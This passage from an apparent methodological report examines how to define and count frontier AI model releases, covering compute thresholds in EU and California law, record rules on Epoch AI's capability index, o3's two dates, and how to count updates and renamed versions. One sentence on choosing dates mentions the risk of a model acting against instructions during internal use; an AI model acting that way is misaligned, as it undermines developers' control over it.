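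Inflection-2's developer reported using $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. This qualifies the model for a list of models with "at least" $10^{25}$ FLOP but, if the figure is exact, not for a legal presumption that requires more than $10^{25}$. For the successor model, Inflection-2.5, the developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ because Inflection-2.5 performed better than Inflection-2.

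Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have a compute figure above California's threshold. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI's range for it starts at $5 \times 10^{25}$. Grok 4 would be a third, but it came out after the list's last entries.

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that almost none of the past year's leading models had even a rough compute estimate, and none of their developers had reported a figure directly. As of 2026, nobody outside the companies and a few regulators can say whether 10, 30 or 80 models exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP.

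Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). If Anthropic counted compute as SB 53 does, most of these models were not frontier models under California law, and a dataset that used SB 53's definition as its inclusion rule would leave out most of a leading company's releases that year.

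### Why a fixed threshold captures more releases every year

Suppose five developers each release three models a year: a large one, a medium one with a twentieth of the large one's compute, and a small one with a twentieth of the medium one's. The compute used for each size quadruples every year. The table shows the compute of each size in FLOP and how many of the year's 15 releases pass each of three rules.

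| Year | Large | Medium | Small | Above $10^{25}$ | Above $10^{26}$ | Above a tenth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | $1 \times 10^{24}$ | $5 \times 10^{22}$ | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | $8 \times 10^{25}$ | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | $2 \times 10^{23}$ | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | $3.2 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $8 \times 10^{23}$ | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 10 | 5 | 5 |
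| 5 | $5.1 \times 10^{27}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Under the $10^{25}$ rule, the number of frontier releases triples in five years. If the releases are evenly spaced, the mean gap between them falls from 73 days to 24. The gap shrinks because companies' medium and small models start to cross the threshold, but someone who saw only this series would wrongly conclude that companies had sped up.

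The same thing happens in Kumar and Manning's forecast, and a little algebra shows why. Let $L$ be the compute of the year's largest model and $s$ its share of all training compute that year. In their data, models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. If that holds exactly, the number of models released that year with more than $F$ FLOP is

$$N(F) = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{L}{F}.$$

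For a relative threshold, $F = L/10$ and $N = 2.3/s$, so the count depends only on how concentrated training compute is, not on the size of the largest model. A median count of 14 to 16 implies that the largest run uses about 15% of the total. For a fixed $F$, each fourfold rise in $L$ adds $\ln 4 / s$ models to the annual count, or about nine at the same 15% share.

The stable median of 14 to 16 largely follows from the assumptions, since Kumar and Manning took the division of compute between large and small models from the past and held it roughly constant. Epoch AI made different assumptions, and in its median scenario the yearly number of notable models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows from a historical median of three to 11 by 2030. A relative threshold removes the growth that comes from cheaper computing, but the count still rises when more developers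 can afford the largest runs.

The number of models above the $10^{23}$ line has already grown in this way. Developers had trained only two such models in 2020, but they released more than 40 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324. Some of this growth came from new companies, so the fixed line doesn't explain all of it.

### The case for a line known in advance

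A fixed threshold lets a company tell in advance whether it will cross it, which matters much more to companies than to researchers. The EU's early notification rule depends on this. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definition of a frontier model, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it.

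A rule based on rank fails the first of these tests. In the invented series of twelve models, F missed the top ten but would have made it if released 40 days earlier, so its developer could not have known when training began whether F would qualify. The developer would also have needed its rivals' compute figures, which they mostly keep secret.

A rising count of covered models is not necessarily a problem for regulators, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous once ten more capable models exist. It does add to their workload, and Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

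Both laws provide for changes. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself and, according to its *General FAQ*, must do so when technology requires it. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In California, the Department of Technology's first recommendations for changes are due by 1 January 2027. Only the Legislature can adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly.

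Any change to the legal definition would create a break in a series that follows it. If regulators raised the threshold from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ in year 5 of the table, the count would drop from 15 to 10 even though companies had released the same models. Someone compiling a dataset can avoid this by recording each model's estimated compute, with its margin of error, and then applying one threshold to the whole period.

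## OpenAI's o3 in Epoch's capability data: one model, two dates

A record rule counts a model as frontier only if it outscored every earlier release. The rule does not need the compute figures that most leading developers keep secret, but it is very sensitive to dates. OpenAI's o3 has two dates in Epoch AI's data, almost four months apart, and the choice between them changes which models ever held the record.

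### How a model sets a record

Epoch AI applies the rule to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of capability that it estimates from more than 50 benchmarks. In mid-2026 the index covered 168 models released since the start of 2023. A model with score $s_i$ and date $t_i$ sets a record if

$$s_i > \max_{j:\,t_j < t_i} s_j,$$

and it leads until the date of the next record. If two models released on the same day both qualify, the one with the higher score takes the lead. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. Both beat the previous record of 130.0, and o1-mini took the lead with 136.6 against 135.8.

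A model's date determines when its lead starts, which earlier models it has to beat, and which later models have to beat it. Moving one model to an earlier date can take a record away from another, even if the other model's date and score are correct. This cannot happen under a fixed compute threshold, where a wrong date only changes the month in which a release is counted.

Scores can also change after a release, because Epoch AI refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks. In its mid-2026 table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released 47 days earlier, scored 161.3, so Fable 5 set no record. In the data accessed on 1 September 2026 for a later Epoch AI analysis, Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, so Fable 5 now counted as having set a record when it was released in June.

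METR publishes another measure used to track records, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. But a model can only set a record if someone has tested it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip releases and that its results shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the most capable models. In May 2026 METR had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. It did have one for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had no score in Epoch AI's mid-2026 table. The two sources could therefore show different record holders even if they ranked the models they had in common in the same order.

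Like a missing compute figure, a missing test result for a strong model can let a weaker one qualify. A late result has the same effect until it is added. METR added Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after its release, so any list of records compiled in between could not include it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page has the same gaps because it takes its figures directly from METR.

Measurement error is another problem. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models' results are correlated, but a small improvement on the previous record may well be noise.

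### Two date columns

Epoch AI's main database has a single date field, but its mid-2026 table of benchmark results has two, "Publication date" and "Version release date". The publication date appears to apply to the model as a whole, since the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o are all dated 13 May 2024. The version release date applies to the specific version tested.

| Model | Publication date | Version release date | Days from publication to release |
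|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| Grok-3 mini | 19 February 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 49 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5 September 2025 | 24 September 2025 | 19 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 29 February 2024 | −4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 February 2026 | 27 January 2026 | −6 |

The publication date marks different events for different models. For o3 it is the day OpenAI announced the model, and for o1 it is the day OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT. The version release date for o1 is the day developers could call it through the API. Kimi K2.5's publication date comes after its release, probably because it is the date of a technical paper. At least one publication date is probably a typing error, since Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite has a publication date of 5 February 2024 and a release date of 5 February 2025.

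Grok-3 mini has two release dates as well as a publication date. The mid-2026 table lists a beta version released on 9 April 2025 and a later version released on 24 June. The September data has one row for the model and uses the June date, which is 125 days after the publication date.

### How long o1 led

With the release dates and scores in the September data, o1 took the lead on 17 December 2024 and kept it until Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it on 31 March 2025. Its 104-day lead was the second longest, after GPT-4's 352 days. The table shows the effect of moving o3 to its announcement date and changing nothing else.

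| Model | ECI | Days in the lead, o3 dated 16 April 2025 | Days in the lead, o3 dated 20 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 96 | 96 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 104 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 16 | Never leads |
| o3 | 147.1 | 55 | 172 |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | 58 | 58 |

With the December date, o1 leads for only three days. Gemini 2.5 Pro drops off the list because the higher-scoring o3 is already on it when Gemini comes out. Google then has no record between GPT-4's release and Gemini 3 Pro's in November 2025. o3 now has the second-longest lead, about half as long as GPT-4's.

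Changing o3's date hardly affects how long a model typically leads. Seventeen models have led since GPT-4, and the 16 completed leads have a median length of 48 days. With the other date for o3, there are 15 completed leads with a median of 47 days. The claim that a new model usually takes the lead about every seven weeks therefore doesn't depend on o3's date, but claims about the longest leads or which companies have led do.

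Dating o3 to December would also make progress look more sudden. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the records set by reasoning models and found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year. On 16 April 2025 the line was at about 145.7, and o3 was 1.4 points above it. On 20 December 2024 the line was at about 141.1, so o3 would have been almost six points above it and well above the 90% prediction interval's upper limit of about 144. Refitting the line with the new date would reduce the gap somewhat, but o3 would still look like a jump followed by months without progress.

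Much smaller differences in dates can matter when a claim involves a round number. In its mid-2026 analysis of leads, Epoch AI says that no model after GPT-4 has stayed on top for 100 days or more. It counts 98 days for o1, ending the lead on 25 March, when Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The September data uses 31 March instead, which extends the lead to 104 days. Counting from o1's arrival in ChatGPT on 5 December to 25 March gives 110.

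How long each lead lasts also depends on how much better a model must be to take the lead. Epoch AI counts any increase and notes that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant ones. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead by scoring 0.3 points higher, although the 90% confidence interval for each score is more than six points wide. If a new leader had to beat the old one by at least one point, there would be 13 leaders after GPT-4 instead of 17. o3-pro would no longer count, so o3's lead would grow from 55 days to 113 and become longer than o1's, even with o3 dated to April.

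### The o3 that OpenAI showed in December

A strong objection to the December date is that the model OpenAI showed then was not the one it released in April. On 20 December OpenAI presented benchmark results but no product. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), live-blogging the event, noticed the title "Early evals for OpenAI o3" and concluded that there would probably be no new model to try. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) reported the same day that OpenAI had not said when customers might get o3.

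ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, tested both models. OpenAI had invited it to present results at the December event. When o3 came out, ARC Prize added a notice to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, its original post, saying OpenAI had confirmed that the released version was not the one in the December test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls the earlier model o3-preview and lists several differences:

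- OpenAI described the April release as a different model, which it had tuned for chat and other products.
- o3-preview handled only text, while the released o3 could also take images.
- OpenAI had used 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in training o3-preview but did not train the released model directly on it.
- The released model could not use as much computing power to answer a question.

On ARC-AGI-1's semi-private test set, o3-preview scored 76% with its lower compute setting and 88% with the higher one. The released o3 scored 41% on low reasoning effort and 53% on medium. On high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, too few for a reliable score. These gaps are large enough that one model's score should not be used for the other, but they don't measure how much weaker the released model was in general, because the two models had different amounts of compute and only one had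 trained on the benchmark's data.

The objection to the 172-day lead is therefore correct. Epoch AI's score of 147.1 is for the version released on 16 April 2025, and o3-preview has no ECI score. A careful dataset would have separate rows for the two models. The row for o3-preview would have an announcement date but no availability date, so o3-preview would not appear in a list of models that people could use.

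Someone interested in what developers had shown they could build might still want o3-preview on the list. To end o1's lead in December, it would have needed an ECI above 142.7. That seems likely, because ARC Prize verified o3-preview's scores as the best on its benchmark at the time, and SiliconANGLE's report describes significant improvements over earlier models. To keep Gemini 2.5 Pro from ever leading, o3-preview would have needed at least 144.6, which is harder to judge from the published results. Even with o3-preview on the list, the three-day figure for o1's lead would be wrong, because it compares o1's API date with o3's announcement date. o1 had been in ChatGPT since 5 December, so its lead would have lasted at least 15 days.

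Using the publication date for every model would create a larger error of the same kind. The September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro has an ECI of 132.7 and a publication date of 15 February 2024, when Google announced the original. With that date, it would lead for 210 days, until o1-mini, and Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would never lead. But Google did not release that version until September. The earliest version with an ECI score, from May 2024, scored only 127.2.

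### Checking the dates against the developers' own

The release dates in Epoch AI's September data can be compared with those in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a study of how US bond yields moved around major model releases. The July 2026 version lists 31 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with links to the developers' posts. Andrews and Farboodi took each release date from the developer's website whenever possible.

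Of the 24 models on both lists, 17 have the same date in each. The table shows the other seven and GPT-4 Turbo, which is not on the economists' list. The comparison date for GPT-4 Turbo comes from Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, which has a separate row for the first version.

| Model, as Epoch AI labels it | Epoch AI's date | Comparison date | Difference | Likely source of Epoch AI's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
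| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) | 25 January 2024 | 6 November 2023 | 80 days late | A later preview |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 4 March 2024 | 4 days early | Snapshot identifier |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 14 May 2024 | 15 February 2024 | 89 days late | A later version |
| Grok-2 (Dec 2024) | 12 December 2024 | 13 August 2024 | 121 days late | A later version |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Feb 2025) | 5 February 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 6 days late | API version |
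| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | 31 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 6 days late | A second preview |
| Grok 3 | 9 April 2025 | 17 February 2025 | 51 days late | API version |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 12 November 2025 | 1 day late | Snapshot identifier |

Some of these are not mistakes. Epoch AI labels its Grok-2 row as the December version, so a December date is correct. Grok 3's date is defensible as an API date, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know when xAI launched the model.

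The version release date for Claude 3 Opus looks like an error, because it matches the date in the model's identifier, not the launch date. Claude 3 Haiku's release date also matches its identifier. Epoch AI's dates for Anthropic's later models do not follow this pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's identifier ends in 20250219, but its release date is listed as 24 February 2025, which agrees with the economists' list. A researcher who wants launch dates cannot rely on either column alone, because the publication date is the right one for Claude 3 Opus and the version release date is the right one for o3.

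OpenAI released a first preview of GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023 and a second on 25 January 2024. Epoch AI groups both under "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)", but the group's row in the September data has the January date.

Correcting these dates would change the lengths of some leads but not the list of leaders. Dating Claude 3 Opus to 4 March would lengthen GPT-4's lead from 352 days to 356. Dating Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March would shorten o1's lead to 98 days and lengthen Gemini's from 16 days to 22. Grok 3 would not have led on either date because its score of 139.1 was below o1's.

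The choice of date came much closer to mattering for GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 125.98 against GPT-4's 126.19. Another quarter of a point would have ended GPT-4's lead after 237 days by GPT-4 Turbo's November date, or 317 days by its January date. The lead would still have been the longest, but it would not have lasted almost a year.

Developers' posts can have misleading dates too. xAI's post about Grok 3 is dated 19 February 2025, but Andrews and Farboodi use 17 February, when xAI presented the model in a livestream. Anthropic's post about Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated 21 June 2024, but they use 20 June because the model's identifier and a Google Cloud announcement both point to that date. A second source, such as a news report from the day or a cloud provider's notice, is worth checking whenever one or two days could change a result.

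### Choosing a date for the question

For studying market reactions, the announcement date is usually best, because prices can respond to a model's reported results before investors have access to the model. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, investors had known for almost four months that it was coming and that an early version had done very well on several benchmarks.

Andrews and Farboodi use release dates. For many models this makes no difference, because developers announce and release them on the same day. Where the dates differ, their list is not entirely consistent. They date Gemini 1.5 Pro to its announcement in February 2024, but Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 January 2025, 50 days after Google first released an experimental version. Their list includes the smaller o3-mini, at 31 January 2025, but not the full o3 at either date.

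Their method reduces the harm from an imprecise date. They measure changes in yields from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after, partly because outside experts sometimes had access to a model early. Each of o3's two dates falls within 30 trading days of another model's release, so any reaction to o3 is mixed with the reaction to that model. Google's first release of Gemini 2.0 Flash in December falls just outside the window around the January date. They also report results for a window of 15 trading days either side, which would miss the news altogether if the date were a month off.

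Investors may also care how a model becomes available. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on an earlier version of the bond study and compares models with downloadable weights to those without. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it finds that yields fall around closed releases and rise around open ones. An event list for this kind of study should record whether a developer announced that it would publish the weights, since pooling the two groups could hide both effects.

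The availability date suits questions about users, as long as the dataset also records who could use the model and through which product or API. A study of whether o3 changed how programmers work should start on 16 April 2025, because customers could not use it before then. For Grok 3, a study of the chatbot's users should start in February 2025, and a study of software built on the API should start in April.

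The same date suits most questions about misuse, since people generally cannot misuse a model they cannot access. It is too late for risks that begin with internal use, such as a model acting against instructions while the developer's staff are using it. Capability trends should use the date when the exact version that produced the score became available, which for o3 is April.

The weights date matters most for studying how far a model can spread beyond its developer's control. A company can shut down an API or ban a user, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. For Kimi K2.5, such a study should use 27 January 2026, which Epoch AI gives as the release date of the open-weight version, rather than the publication date six days later. o3 has no weights date because OpenAI has offered it only as a hosted service.

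## Updates to an existing model: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4

OpenAI used the name o3 for two different models. More often, a developer changes a model after its release and keeps selling it under the same name, so anyone compiling a list has to decide whether the update counts as a new release. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro together have eight versions with separate scores in Epoch AI's data.

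### What changed in each version

The dates and scores below come from Epoch AI's data of September 2026.

| Version | Release date | ECI | Change from previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May) | 6 May 2025 | 143.04 | −1.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 5 June 2025 | 145.84 | +2.80 |
| GPT-4o (May) | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | |
| GPT-4o (August) | 6 August 2024 | 129.05 | +0.25 |
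| GPT-4o (November) | 20 November 2024 | 129.36 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.24 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August 2026 | 155.18 | +5.94 |

Later versions of a model are not always better. The May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than the March version, although the confidence intervals overlap so much that the drop may be noise. Google's identifiers, such as gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, differ only in the date, so they don't indicate which version is better.

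Epoch AI's mid-2026 table lists the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, once dated 5 June with "preview" in the identifier and once dated 17 June without it. Google probably dropped the preview label on 17 June. Epoch AI gives both rows the same score, and its September data keeps only the 5 June date.

GPT-4o's updates barely moved its ECI score, but they changed things the index doesn't measure. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs* (2024) presented the August version as a new model that could keep its answers to a format set by the developer. It also cost 50% less than the May version for input and 33% less for output. In November, OpenAI promised more natural and engaging writing and better handling of uploaded files, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT just improved its creative writing chops* (2024). That update raised GPT-4o's ECI score by only 0.31, but it put the model back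 in first place on Arena's leaderboard, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024).

DeepSeek's August update was much larger. DeepSeek now calls the April version of V4 Pro a preview and the August version the official release. The two have the same basic structure, according to DeepSeek's model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. DeepSeek reports that the model's score rose from 12.8 to 62.7 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, but only from 37.7 to 42.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, without tools. Most of the improvement was in agentic tasks, in which the model uses software over many steps.

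Some updates have no dated API version. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced an API name, chatgpt-4o-latest, that would always point to the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT. An OpenAI developer quoted in *New model chatgpt-4o-latest out on the API* (2024) recommended that most programmers use the dated August version instead. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table includes ChatGPT versions from January and March 2025, but neither has an ECI score. Willison (2025) thought the March version sounded like a significant upgrade, though its release notes were a single tweet. According to a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI did not proactively announce another GPT-4o update that spring because it expected the change to be subtle, and then had to withdraw it.

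OpenAI still has a name of this kind, chat-latest. OpenAI's API changelog records updates to the model behind it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May without changing its name, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes the update as a change to style and response quality. A list that claims to include every snapshot therefore includes only those that the developer has dated or mentioned.

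### Four ways to count an update

A compiler could use any of these rules:

1. **Every snapshot:** count each dated version.
2. **Every new name:** count a version only if the developer sells it under a new name or version number, ignoring date suffixes.
3. **Gains only:** count an update if it scores at least two ECI points more than the last version that counted.
4. **Folding:** treat all point releases as part of the first release, even if they have a new number, as GPT-5.1 does.

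| Rule | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every snapshot with an ECI score | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Every new name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gains of at least two points | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Folding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Counting versions without their own score would raise the snapshot total to at least 12. The mid-2026 table has five identifiers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including two from March and two from June, and at least five versions of GPT-4o.

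The gains rule needs a margin, and no choice is obviously right. A margin of two points is roughly the distance from a recent model's score to either end of its 90% confidence interval. With a margin of one point, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro would also count, because it scored 1.21 points more than the March version. With a margin of six points, V4 Pro 0813 would narrowly fail to count.

The result also depends on which earlier version the compiler uses for comparison. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the May version by 2.80 points, so it would pass a two-point test against that version. But more than half of that gain only made up for the drop in May. Comparing each version with the one before it also misses slow progress. Five updates of one point each would never count, even though they would add up to five points. Comparing each version with the last one that counted avoids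 both problems.

A gains rule can only detect changes that its benchmark measures. Halving the input price probably mattered more to many GPT-4o customers than a quarter of a point on the ECI. Like a record rule, a gains rule depends on test results that can arrive late or change.

Folding updates into the original model gives the same count as counting by name for these three models, but it would also remove GPT-5.1 and many other numbered updates. It resembles how the EU treats a provider's own changes to a model. Compilers who fold updates have to avoid pairing a model's original date with its updated score. If V4 Pro's row kept the April date but used the August score, it would show an open-weight model at 155.2 in April 2026, when the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data was Kimi K2.6, at 151.0.

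Snapshots are the best unit for a study of safety testing. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had no new name and was meant to be minor, yet some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A gains rule is better for a study of capability, where counting snapshots would mostly add noise. Folding updates into the original model suits a study of how often companies build a new model from scratch, though version numbers don't reliably show when they have done so.

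### Two lists and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813

Epoch AI lists 0813 separately from the April version. In *Included benchmarks*, it says it combines results only for models with the same name and release day, and it gives GPT-4o as an example of a model whose versions it keeps separate. It doesn't follow this rule strictly, since it combines the 5 June and 17 June versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The November GPT-4o has its own page, *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*, where Epoch AI ranks it sixth of 81 models at release.

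DemandSphere, a search-analytics company that maintains a table of frontier models for buyers, decided not to add 0813. Its *Changelog* (2026) gives two reasons in the entry for 23 August. 0813 was a "checkpoint refresh" of a model already in the table, according to the entry, and no third party had replicated the gains. Epoch AI's data from 1 September largely resolves the second objection. The ECI uses some developer-reported scores, but only on 14 mostly older benchmarks. The other 45 benchmarks in the current index are Epoch AI's own tests or outside leaderboards.

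The first objection is hard to reconcile with another decision in the same entry. DemandSphere added GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, while noting that it had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further post-training. DemandSphere had only Z.ai's own figures for those gains. On DeepSWE, Z.ai reported a rise from 46.2 to 66.9, less than half the rise that DeepSeek reported for 0813. The clearest difference between the two updates is that only Z.ai changed the version number.

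DemandSphere's choice makes more sense for a buyer's guide than for a history of releases. DeepSeek kept the API name deepseek-v4-pro, so customers who used it got the new version automatically and didn't need a second row. But DemandSphere handled the smaller V4 Flash differently. When DeepSeek updated that model on 31 July, DemandSphere replaced the April version in its existing row, and by October DemandSphere's changelog described V4 Flash as listed from 31 July. Someone who used the table to count releases from the second quarter of 2026 would have found V4 Flash if they checked in May, but not if they checked in October.

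Another option is to follow the developer's own description, as at least one public timeline of language models mainly does. For 0813, the result depends on which of DeepSeek's pages the compiler reads. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) calls it an "Update", but DeepSeek (2026) announced it with the words "We're launching DeepSeek-V4-Pro today!" The date is also uncertain by a day. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, wrote on 12 August that the model was already available through the API and that DeepSeek had no obvious announcement page for it.

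### Renumbering

The main weakness of counting names is that a company can seem to speed up or slow down without changing how often it improves its models. DeepSeek's 2025 change log shows this, although there is no reason to think DeepSeek was trying to influence anyone's count. In the first half of the year, DeepSeek recorded three new models or updates (R1, V3-0324 and R1-0528). In the second half, it recorded new models on four days (V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp and V3.2). A compiler who ignores date suffixes would count one new name in the first half and four in the second, so DeepSeek would seem to have quadrupled its pace when it had gone from three updates to four.

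New version numbers can also come quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and DemandSphere gave each its own row. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same basic price and a lower price for reusing stored input, and OpenAI published no table of benchmark results for it. It may well have been better, but counting names gives two releases in eight days whether it was or not.

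Whether an update has a new number says little about how much the model improved, as these examples from Epoch AI's September data show.

| Update | New version number? | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Yes | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 to 4.1 | Yes | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Yes | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Yes | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o, May to November 2024 | No | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3-0324 | No | +4.0 |
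| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June to October 2024 | No | +4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0813 | No | +5.9 |

Leaving out small version increments, as SwiftAlerts does, removes the incentive to renumber but can also exclude fundamental changes. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released on 10 September 2026, sounds like a minor update to V4 Flash. DeepSeek describes it as the smallest model in a new architecture family, so it was a more fundamental change than 0813 or GLM-5.3.

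Counting releases by name can still be reasonable, because buyers and rivals respond to names. Customers choose models by name. When a developer introduces a new API name, programmers have to decide whether to switch and change their code if they do, while an update behind an old name reaches them automatically. A new name may therefore be the right event to count in a study of adoption or marketing. Names are also public, so two people can usually agree on when one first appeared.

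But updates without a new name can attract attention too. Microsoft's *Announcing a new OpenAI feature for developers on Azure* (2024) promoted the August GPT-4o as OpenAI's "latest model". *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* covered the July update to V4 Flash as part of a month in which competitors cut prices and released updates within days of each other. These examples are evidence that a partner and the press were interested. They aren't evidence that rivals responded, since OpenAI cut the price of one of its small models the day before DeepSeek's update. A researcher could test the defence more directly by comparing how OpenRouter traffic changed after renamed and unrenamed updates with similar gains.

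### Sizes launched together

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Epoch AI and DemandSphere both list them as three models. Counting only flagships, as SwiftAlerts does, would include at most Sol, and counting launches would give one event.

Of the smaller sizes, Terra had an ECI score of 158.9, slightly above that of GPT-5.5, released in April, and Luna scored 156.2, close to GPT-5.4, released in March. Luna launched at a fifth of Sol's price. A study of how quickly a given level of capability becomes cheap would need all three models, and Luna might matter most. None of the three set a record, because even Sol, at 161.1, scored below Claude Fable 5. The launch therefore adds three entries to a dataset that counts models, one to a dataset that counts launches, and none to a dataset that includes only record-setting models.

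The difference is large enough to create an apparent cluster. xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on the same day as GPT-5.6. Only three companies launched models in those two days, but they released five models between them. A strict folding rule would count none of the five, because their version numbers mark them as updates to earlier models.

Grouping releases by launch day can split a model family. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, so anyone who wants one row per family has to decide which date to use.

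### Effort settings

Many models let users choose how much the model reasons before it answers. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table has separate rows for these effort settings because it records which version and setting produced each benchmark result. Claude Opus 4.7 has at least six rows, from no extended reasoning to maximum effort, all with the same release date and ECI score. Counting each row as a release would turn one release into at least six and add at least five gaps of zero days between releases.

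Settings can affect results a lot, as they did for o3 on ARC-AGI-1. But users can choose among them on the day the model comes out, so a tester who tries another setting is not testing a new release. Epoch AI now combines settings by taking the model's highest score on each benchmark. If a model scored 70% on one test and 50% on another with high effort, and 72% and 45% with medium, Epoch AI would use 72% and 50%, though no single setting achieved both. This tends to favour models that testers have tried at more settings.

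Older versions of the index, unlike the current one, listed some models at specific effort settings. Epoch AI's *o1 (high)* gives that setting its own score of 141, and an earlier Epoch AI table lists GPT-5 mini at medium effort and GPT-5 nano at high effort. Counts of scored entries in old and new files therefore measure different things.

Copies of a model on different hosting services cause a similar problem. For example, one row for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, hosted by Parasail, is dated 1 September 2025, 38 days after Alibaba published the model. Effort settings and hosts belong in a table of test results, linked to a table with one row per version. If the version table also records each version's name, original model and launch day, a researcher can apply any of the four rules without collecting the data again.

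## Releases that arrive in stages: restricted access, delayed weights and unconfirmed models

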